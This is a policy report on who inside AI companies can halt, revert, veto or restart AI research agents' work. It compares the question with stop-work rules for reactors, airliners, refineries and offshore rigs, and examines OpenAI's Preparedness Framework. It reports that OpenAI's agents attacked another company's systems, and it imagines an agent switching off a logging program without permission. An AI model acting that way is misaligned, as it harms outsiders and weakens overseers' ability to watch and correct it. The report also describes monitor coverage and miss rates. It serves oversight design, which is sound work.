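# Who may halt, revert or veto the work of AI research agents inside AI companies

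## Automated research and the decisions it leaves to people

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, with limited human direction. Companies that develop large AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use these agents to help build their next models. This is an example of internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases that model. Agents make mistakes, and some have taken harmful actions that nobody asked for. Someone in the company therefore needs the power to stop the agents' work, undo it, forbid it or let it start again.

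A decision right is the recognised power of a named person, body or system to settle a given question. Four decision rights apply directly to the work of research agents. To halt is to stop work under way. To revert is to undo finished work and return to an earlier state. To veto is to forbid work before it begins or before it moves to its next stage. To restart is to let halted work continue. Someone else in the company may also have the power to override, which means setting aside another holder's decision to stop or continue.

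### One task from request to merged change

Suppose a researcher suspects that her company's training code wastes memory, and that storing intermediate results differently would let the same chips train a larger model. She gives an agent a few sentences stating the goal, the part of the codebase to look at, and a limit on computing time. The agent reads the code, drafts a change, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. Then, on the company's cluster, the pool of linked computers that all its researchers share, it trains one small model with the old code and another with the new, and compares their memory use and quality. If the result disappoints, it tries something else, perhaps handing part of the work to other agents. Some hours later it writes up what it found and submits the change to be merged into the codebase that everyone else's work draws on. Once the change is merged, every new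 training job that starts from the shared code uses it.

The example is invented, but its steps match what the companies describe. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents built on its Claude models now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In one real case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some written context and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, compared with the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. This access to running jobs could also have let a mistake spread quickly.

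Agents can also work on more open-ended problems. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

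OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still choose the problems and judge the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the findings. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of that output, and OpenAI states that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". The amount of text is weak evidence of who is deciding, however, because a decision takes few words. Some evidence also suggests that agents' judgement is improving. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session in an unproductive direction and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, in 64% of cases. Where the researcher's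 choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### How much of the research is automated

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that coding agents had still more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree.

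A second figure, more relevant to authority, is Anthropic's September report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

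The step from AL3 to AL4 changes what it takes to stop an agent. A person who closely directs an agent can often stop the work by withholding the next instruction, but an agent that leads the work will continue unless somebody intervenes.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The count excludes the company's other platforms and does not measure how much useful work the agents did.

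OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Human direction is still substantial, with people intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans'.

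The companies made all these measurements themselves, and no outside audit of them is publicly known. The closest is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which addresses the related question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased results and to staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. This is consistent with an index with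 nothing at AL5, but it does not confirm the 26%.

Readers can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster.

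In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a rule takes effect at a threshold, whoever judges whether the company has reached it also decides whether the rule applies. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure, which makes that judgement more difficult.

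### The four decisions on the same task

In the memory example, the first chance to intervene is a veto. Someone could forbid the task at the outset, allow the small experiment but forbid a large one, or refuse the merge. A veto is seldom urgent, since the work waits for the decision. It delays the work and may prevent an improvement, but its holder can lift it the next day. The difficulty is knowing enough to decide, because nobody knows what the agent will do before the work begins, and by the time of the merge there is a great deal to read.

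A halt is different because the agent keeps acting while people decide. Suppose it runs short of memory during the experiment and shuts down a logging program to free some. Every further minute leaves more activity unrecorded, so whoever may halt the agent has to act within minutes or seconds. Halting it loses the computation done since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state partway through training). If the agent turns out to have shut down only its own test program, this was a false halt, meaning that someone stopped safe work. A missed halt is a failure to stop unsafe work. In a single small experiment, a false halt wastes a few hours of computing, while a missed one may lead to lasting harm. This is a reason to let many people halt experiments of that size.

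Broader halts disrupt more research. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. OpenAI then temporarily shut down the service on which it ran training, and computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. A narrower restriction in August moved work on one model, Astra, into more secure environments. Computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but other models used about 85% of the computing this freed, so the restriction mainly disrupted the Astra project.

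Suppose the change merges on Tuesday, and on Thursday somebody finds that it rounds numbers in a way that slightly damages every model trained with it. Restoring the old code takes minutes. By Thursday, though, other training jobs have used the new code, other agents have written changes that depend on it, and a researcher on another team has drawn conclusions from the results. Reverting only the code leaves all of this in place, while reverting more throws away other people's work. A revert is less urgent than a halt, but it becomes more disruptive with each day of waiting. If the revert proves mistaken, the company can restore the new code more easily than the models and days of work it discarded.

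Halted work rarely has to restart at once, although idle staff and missed dates make it feel urgent. The problem that prompted the halt may remain, and a second halt would not undo harm done in between. The person deciding may therefore ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. A restart can also be partial. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let some workloads resume under stronger controls and kept others paused.

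Since a halt needs speed and a restart needs evidence, there is no reason why the same person should hold both rights.

### Who could hold these rights

Those who might hold the power to halt, revert or veto an AI research agent's work differ in how fast they can act, how much they know about the work, and what they stand to lose by stopping it.

- Automated monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that check what agents do. They alone can examine every action before it takes effect. A company can make such a control fail-closed, so that work stops when the control system itself breaks down.
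- Individual staff, such as the researcher who set the task or the engineer on duty, are often the first people to notice that something is wrong. They may have stop-work authority, the right of a worker to stop a task believed to be unsafe without first asking a superior.
- Safety and security teams know the threats and do not answer for the project's deadline, but they may not understand the experiment well enough to see what a halt would break.
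- Research leads do understand it, and can say what depends on a given piece of code. They also want the result.
- Executives can weigh a project against the rest of the company's business, and feel commercial pressure most directly. Staff bodies and officers may advise them or act for them. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews risk and advises its leadership, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy.
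- The board, and bodies connected with it, can overrule executives or replace them, but meet too seldom to stop an experiment. Examples are the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security at OpenAI, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a trust separate from the shareholders that elects directors and has oversight powers under the same policy.

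An escalation path connects these levels by fixing the order in which a disputed decision moves up and the time limit at each level.

### Why ordinary approval falls behind

In ordinary management, a subordinate proposes work and waits for a superior to read the proposal and answer. This works only if proposals arrive no faster than the superior can read them. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, or about 370 a second. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an online monitor checked every action on the platform before execution, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. A second system examines the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

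People thus see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system has already flagged as suspicious. Whether that is enough depends on how good the filters are. The low rate of blocking does not settle this, because it could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic's retrospective test of its automated code reviewer gives some idea of how much automated checks can miss. The reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

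People can hardly read everything that agents produce. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an internal Anthropic study from October, which estimated that in some teams reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the October study also found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising agents grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The waiting shows that agents still have to stop for people at many points, but it also gives the company a standing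 reason to let them do more without asking.

A veto also has to come before the work is merged. An agent can begin and finish a two-hour task between two meetings, and other agents can start building on the result within minutes of the merge. If a change is merged on Tuesday and a manager first looks at it on Thursday, she is too late to veto it, though she may not realize this. She can only accept the change or revert it, along with whatever now depends on it. To keep the veto, the company has to decide beforehand which steps must wait for a person, and make the agents' tools enforce the wait.

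## Who may stop work in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants

Reactors, airliners, refineries and oil rigs can kill people if work continues after it has become dangerous, and governments have written rules on who may stop it. The examples here are American, and most come from the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the collected rules of the US federal agencies. In a citation such as 10 CFR 50.54, 10 is the title, which covers energy, and 50.54 is the section. The rules differ over who may stop the work, what danger justifies stopping it, who may overrule the decision, and what protects the person who made it afterwards.

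### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the operators of commercial reactors individually. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), the company running a plant may let only these operators and supervised trainees work the controls. Plant procedures authorize and require the operator on duty to shut down the reactor if she judges it unsafe, or if a reading passes a protective limit and the automatic system fails to act. She does not need a manager's permission. A manager who disagrees but has no licence must get a licensed operator to restart the reactor, and that operator answers personally to the NRC.

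Part 53, a newer set of rules, covers two situations somewhat like the supervision of AI agents. The first is load following, in which a reactor raises or lowers its output to match demand on the electricity grid. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows this only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse demands that could threaten safe operation. Any one of the three is enough, so the veto may be fully automated. The second is the loading or moving of fuel, which must usually be directly supervised by a licensed person who has no other duties at the time.

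An action other than stopping is sometimes safest, and a plant's licence may forbid it. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to address this problem in 1982, its rules allowed no departures from licence conditions. A 1983 rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action outside its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Under 10 CFR 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure.

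The industry later disagreed about those last three words. In 2004 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff approved a template for plant security plans in which even the highest-ranking official on site, such as the emergency director, needed a licensed senior operator's approval to depart from the plant's licence. Some people in the industry asked whether this contradicted the NRC's earlier position. *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft NRC notice, explains that the senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither a licence nor the operator's agreement. A company may still choose to require both approvals. The NRC issued the final notice that October.

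One weakness of this arrangement is that the more senior person may know less about the reactor. But somebody can always decide, because a senior operator is on shift at all hours and can act without waiting to reach an executive. The rule covers only departures from the licence and does not by itself give a superior the power to cancel an operator's shutdown.

#### Quality staff

Quality assurance staff at a nuclear plant look for dangers that begin long before control room operators could notice them, such as a bad weld or a part made of the wrong steel. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets out their authority. Its first criterion requires that they have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, to initiate, recommend or provide solutions, and to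 verify that others have carried these out. They must report to a level of management high enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Those responsible for quality at a site must also have direct access to whatever level of management they need.

The tenth criterion of Appendix B provides for hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until a designated representative has inspected or witnessed it and consented. Appendix B never uses the words "stop work", and hold points are the nearest thing in it. A hold point is a strong veto because the work waits if the inspector is late or undecided, but it covers only the stages marked in the documents beforehand.

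Nuclear plants' own quality programmes give some staff the power to halt work. One Nuclear Regulatory Commission document describes designated quality staff, sufficiently free from operational pressure, who have a written responsibility to stop work that is harming safety. The industry standard NQA-1, as reproduced by EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, also requires that the further processing, delivery, installation or use of a defective item be controlled until someone has decided what to do with it. This keeps the defect from spreading into other work in the meantime.

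Quality staff remain employees of the company they check, or of its contractors. Appendix B specifies how high in management they report, but not whose decision prevails if the executive at that level disagrees with them. Federal law protects them from some of the consequences of such a disagreement. A Department of Energy guide to reporting safety concerns lists 42 U.S.C. 5851, which prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations of nuclear safety law or refuse to take part in them. The same law covers reactor operators.

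#### Energy Department sites

Contractors mostly run the nuclear weapons plants and research laboratories that the Department of Energy owns. Their workers have an individual right to stop work under 10 CFR Part 851. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities* distinguishes this right from the right to refuse a task. A worker may refuse a task if she reasonably believes that it puts her at imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is too little time to get the hazard corrected through normal procedures. She may stop work if she discovers that employees face "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards".

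The right to stop is wider because it also covers other people's tasks and hazards that are serious but not imminent. However, the worker must use it "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in the site's approved safety programme. Some such condition is probably unavoidable, since without one anyone could close a laboratory out of spite. But it lets an employer argue afterwards that a halt that proved unnecessary was irresponsible, and a worker who expects that argument may hesitate. The Department of Energy's poster on workers' rights, *Job safety and health* (2024), omits the condition and lists a right to "stop work in imminently dangerous conditions".

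Both rights concern danger to workers. As worded, neither would apply to an experiment that threatened only people outside the site, and a worker would have to report that concern by another route. Workers who face retaliation for using their rights can complain under a separate set of rules, 10 CFR Part 708. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* for that part, it covers retaliation for refusing to take part in dangerous activities and for disclosing dangers to the public.

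### Aircraft

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any of the general flying rules as far as needed to deal with it, without anyone's approval. She must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it asks for one. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so in practice she can halt a flight only by refusing to depart, turning back, diverting or landing.

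On scheduled airline flights, the pilot and a dispatcher on the ground are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight, as AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) explains. The dispatcher plans the route and fuel with the pilot and follows the flight until it lands. For charter flights, the airline instead lists the people who may exercise control over the flight.

Although the pilot in command and the dispatcher have joint responsibility, either one's opinion that a flight is unsafe is enough to cancel it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), 14 CFR 121.533, makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or replanning a flight if "in his opinion or the opinion of the pilot in command" it cannot operate safely as planned. The wording was the same in 2025. Under 14 CFR 121.663, however, the pilot and dispatcher may sign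 the release for a flight only if they both believe it can be made safely.

Letting either of two people cancel a flight stops more dangerous flights than relying on one person, but it also cancels more safe ones. Suppose each person would fail to recognise 10% of dangerous flights and would wrongly cancel 1% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would miss the danger in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous flights. The share of safe flights cancelled would rise to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, because one person's mistake is enough to cancel a flight. More generally, if each of *n* people has a missed-halt rate *m* and a false-halt rate *f*, the group's rates are *m*ⁿ and 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Ten people with the same figures would miss almost no dangerous flights but would cancel nearly 10% of safe ones.

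The real gain is smaller because mistakes are rarely independent. A pilot and a dispatcher who read the same wrong weather forecast will probably both approve the flight. It helps somewhat that they have different information, since the dispatcher can see weather and traffic along the whole route while the pilot can see the aircraft.

Under 14 CFR 121.627, a pilot in flight may not continue towards the planned airport if either she or the dispatcher believes that the flight cannot be completed safely, unless she believes there is no safer procedure. The pilot therefore makes the final decision, but she may overrule the dispatcher only on grounds of safety. This suits the situation because she alone controls the aircraft and a long argument by radio could itself be dangerous.

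These rules give an airline's managers no power to release a flight over the objection of its pilot or dispatcher, but managers can still apply pressure. An FAA circular records that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. The recommendation came from its investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000. Pilots and dispatchers have some defence against such pressure because they could lose their FAA certificates for approving an unsafe flight. AIR21, a federal law passed in 2000, also bars airlines from retaliating against employees who report safety violations.

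### Chemical plants and refineries

The main federal rule for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals is 29 CFR 1910.119, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. It requires employers to have written operating procedures that set out the conditions requiring an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators, so that it is carried out safely and in time. The qualification matters because closing the wrong valve first can raise the pressure somewhere else. The rule does not address what happens if an operator's supervisor wants the unit to keep running.

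California went further in *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (Title 8, section 5189.1 of the California Code of Regulations), which took effect in October 2017. It requires operating procedures to expressly give qualified operators the authority to shut down a process, partly or completely. A separate provision on stop-work procedures divides authority between the operator and everyone else on the site.

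If a contractor's welder notices that a valve near her job is leaking a flammable gas, she may refuse to weld, because the task could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. She may also recommend that the operator in charge shut down the unit, but she may not shut it down herself. That decision belongs to the operator, who is qualified to make it and knows what else depends on the unit and how to close it safely. The employer must document the welder's recommendation, so an operator who rejects it knows there will be a record if the gas later ignites.

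The operator's ground for a shutdown is a "process safety hazard", meaning any process hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm. The danger need not be imminent, so a corroding pipe that might fail next month would qualify. This threshold is much lower than the one a worker at an Energy Department site must meet to decline a task. That seems right for a trained person whose decision has effects across the plant and is recorded.

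The stop-work provision does not specify who, if anyone, may overrule the operator, and it does not forbid her superiors to do so. The rule is stricter when a team that has analysed hazards recommends a change. The employer may reject the recommendation only by showing in writing that it rests on material factual errors, is not relevant to process safety or is infeasible. Cost alone does not make it infeasible. The employer must also let the team comment on the rejection, and must keep the comments. A company could apply the same procedure to halts.

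The rule lets people report hazards anonymously and requires the employer to answer written reports within 30 days. At least every five years, a team that includes an employee representative must assess the refinery's safety culture. The assessment must cover whether the employer has procedures to keep bonuses and other incentives from discouraging reports. People who raise concerns are protected against dismissal mainly by general labour law.

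Some evidence suggests that the rule as a whole has worked. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports that safety has improved significantly since refineries came into compliance, though the industry still has significant upsets. This is the regulator's own assessment. The rule also introduced new hazard analyses, investigations and staffing reviews, so it is impossible to tell how much the stop-work procedures contributed. California legislators evidently thought the procedures worth keeping, since SB 966, a 2025–26 bill that the California Legislature analysed, proposed to put the same three powers into statute.

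### Offshore oil

The US rules for offshore oil and gas contain the clearest separation between stopping work and allowing it to resume. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), issued three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, introduced stop-work authority for everyone on a rig or platform and "ultimate work authority" for one person.

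The first of these is in 30 CFR 250.1930, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. All personnel, including contractors, have the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk or danger, which means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A cook who sees oil leaking into the sea can therefore stop the work causing the leak, even if nobody on board is in danger. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job then makes sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, so the person who called the halt doesn't need to know how to carry it out.

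Only the person with ultimate work authority may let the work resume. Under 30 CFR 250.1931, the company must define who holds this authority at all times, and everyone must know who it is, including when the role passes to someone else. If several rigs or vessels are working together, one person must have authority over the whole operation. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action she judges most effective.

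She may restart the work once she determines that the imminent danger "does not exist or no longer exists", either because the crew has removed it or because the halt was mistaken from the beginning. She may not accept a remaining danger because the rig is behind schedule. Resuming work could do more harm than stopping it, and she must put her decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable. The person who stopped the work has no similar duty.

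Offshore, the person with ultimate work authority, such as a rig manager, works for the company or its contractor, and the rule does not require that person to be independent of production. That person can end a halt on their own judgement. An airline captain and a dispatcher also work for an employer with a schedule, but each needs the other's agreement to proceed.

Workers may use their authority "without fear of reprisal", but the rule does not set out what a worker can do if her employer punishes her anyway. The bureau enforces the rule against the company. An accredited outside organisation must audit the safety programme every three years, under a team leader with no affiliation to the company. If the programme falls short, the bureau can impose civil penalties or begin proceedings to disqualify the company from operating offshore. The company must also train new arrivals in the stop-work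 procedures and review those procedures at every safety meeting. This repetition is meant to make stopping feel normal, because people with the formal right to stop work often do not use it.

### The rules compared

All of these rules let someone stop the work on a reasonable belief that there is danger, or in aviation on an opinion, without proof. The rules differ much more over what happens after the work stops.

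| Setting | Who may stop | Ground | Who may overrule or restart | What protects the person who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor control room | Licensed operator | Reactor unsafe, or past a protective limit | Management, but only licensed operators may work the controls | Ban on retaliation for reporting violations or refusing to take part in them |
| Reactor quality assurance | Designated quality staff; inspectors at hold points | Work or parts that do not meet requirements | Appendix B does not settle this | Independence from cost and schedule; access to senior management; ban on retaliation |
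| Energy Department sites | Any worker | Imminent danger or other serious hazard to employees | Depends on the site's procedures | Complaint procedure and ban on retaliation, if the halt was "justifiable and responsible" |
| Airliner before departure | Pilot or dispatcher | Either one's opinion that the flight is unsafe | Nobody named; release needs both | FAA certificates; ban on retaliation for reporting violations |
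| Airliner in flight | Pilot; the dispatcher's objection also counts | Either one's opinion that the flight is unsafe | Pilot, if there is no safer procedure | As before departure |
| Chemical plants, federal rule | Qualified operators | Conditions in the plant's written procedures | Not stated | General labour law |
| California refineries | Operator in charge; others may refuse a task or recommend a shutdown | Hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious harm | Not stated | Records of recommendations; anonymous reports; general labour law |
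| Offshore oil and gas | Anyone on board | Imminent risk of death, serious harm or significant environmental harm | Holder of ultimate work authority, if there is no imminent danger | Company procedures must rule out reprisal; outside audits and penalties |

### How far the analogy with AI research agents holds

A right to stop work is easier to use in these industries because their hazards are mostly known, they usually have a physical state in which the danger is under control, and an outside regulator backs the rules. For AI research agents, the hazards are partly known and a comparable safe state is available to a large extent, but outside regulation is mostly missing.

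A California refinery must write down the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, and the consequences of going outside them. An operator who sees a reading above the limit can shut down the unit without first working out what will go wrong. AI companies can similarly list in advance some agent actions that justify a halt. Entering another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, is plainly a reason to halt, and so is switching off a logging program without permission.

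Other warning signs are harder to turn into limits. Nobody knows how many unexplained messages between agents are too many, or how far a model may exceed expected performance before its training should stop. A refinery's chemistry stays much the same, while an AI company replaces its models every few months, and METR's researchers have found the relevant abilities increasingly hard to measure. If companies allowed halts only for hazards on a list, they would miss new ones. The aviation standard, under which a qualified person's opinion is enough, fits this uncertainty better than fixed limits.

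The danger also falls on different people. Pilots, refinery operators and rig crews have a strong reason to stop work because they may die in the accidents they are supposed to prevent, whereas a researcher is physically unharmed when an agent damages someone else's servers. An AI company that copied the Energy Department's wording would create a right that hardly anyone could use, because an agent writing code seldom puts employees in physical danger. The offshore rule is a better model because its grounds for stopping work include harm to the environment. An AI company would need to extend those grounds to cover harm to outsiders, to the company's own monitoring and security, and to the models it is training.

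AI research agents are generally easier to stop safely than reactors or aircraft. A reactor continues to produce heat after shutdown and needs cooling, and an airliner is not safe until it has landed. Stopping an agent's processes ends its activity at once and in most cases loses only the computation since the last checkpoint. A company can therefore let many more people halt a small experiment than could safely shut down a refinery unit. It also has less need of California's distinction between those who recommend a shutdown and those who decide on it.

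This holds as long as the work stays on computers the company controls. Halting an agent does not withdraw a file it has already sent to somebody else or remove a flaw from a model trained on its code. Some tasks are also dangerous to interrupt halfway. An agent stopped while moving data between two storage systems may leave both incomplete. For such tasks the offshore division of labour makes sense, where anyone may order the stop but the person in charge of the work makes sure it is orderly.

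No US agency does for AI research agents what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. None licenses the people who supervise the agents, approves the limits on the agents' work, or inspects AI companies to check whether employees can stop the agents. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic was the nearest equivalent, but it depended on the company's cooperation.

Before a California refinery increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more for longer than 90 days, a team must assess in writing how the change would affect safety. No comparable rule required Anthropic to assess the eightfold rise in the code that its typical engineer merges, although that rise greatly increases the amount of work somebody must answer for.

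Supervision by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is becoming lighter. In July 2026 it proposed letting plants choose a more flexible quality assurance framework (*NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' law firm blog, *Up & Atom*, reports that the commission has also approved revisions that reflect a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources. A reactor operator still gets her licence from the NRC. It expires if she loses her job, but federal law forbids her employer to punish her for reporting violations or refusing to take part in them. An AI researcher who halts a colleague's agents has only the authority her company gives her, and if the company withdraws it, she has no equivalent of the NRC to turn to.

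## Who decides at AI companies, according to their own documents

Several AI companies have published frontier safety policies that commit them to testing their most capable models for dangerous abilities and applying stronger safeguards once a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies commonly commit the company to halting development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and include some form of oversight to make sure the company keeps its promises.

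These policies and the companies' posts about their safeguards are the main public evidence of who has the right to decide what. Companies wrote most of the policies to decide whether a whole model is too dangerous to develop further or release. Once a model is cleared, agents running on it may carry out thousands of research tasks before anyone has to make such a decision again.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

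OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety policy. The second version is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it by late November 2026. When it published another policy in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company was still rating new models by the framework's levels in November.

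The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, High for a model that makes an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for one that creates a new kind of danger.

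When OpenAI wants to release a model that may have crossed one of these thresholds, staff test it and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more testing. If it has crossed the threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The SAG then recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or proposes stricter conditions.

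The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership is responsible for "making all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy the model. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review those decisions and demand reports. The board may, where necessary, "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

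The SAG is therefore mainly advisory, and it depends heavily on the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Leadership may also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule sensibly lets leadership halt dangerous work in an emergency without waiting for a committee, but it also lets leadership approve a deployment before the SAG has finished its review. The framework has no equivalent of the nuclear requirement that quality staff be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule.

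The SAG settles a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This second power may matter a lot, because a model outside the framework skips all the other steps. It is unclear what happens if the chief executive disagrees, since the framework gives the SAG the "final determination" on coverage and leadership "all final decisions".

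### How far the framework reaches research agents

OpenAI applies the framework to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include "significant agents deployed only internally", if they represent a substantial increase in capability. The chief executive's power to refuse a deployment therefore covers the first internal use of a powerful new research agent.

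The framework probably does not cover what the agent does next. In the memory example, it could govern the decision to let researchers use the agent at all, but not the experiment or the merge. A change in an agent's permissions is harder to classify, because the framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model if they mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Letting agents start large training runs without asking might be such a change, and the SAG would then have to determine whether the framework applies.

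OpenAI's framework requires little of the company when a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security. If a model reaches High for cyberattack abilities, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before using the model internally on a large scale. The framework does not require those safeguards for self-improvement, although research agents are the most obvious source of that risk.

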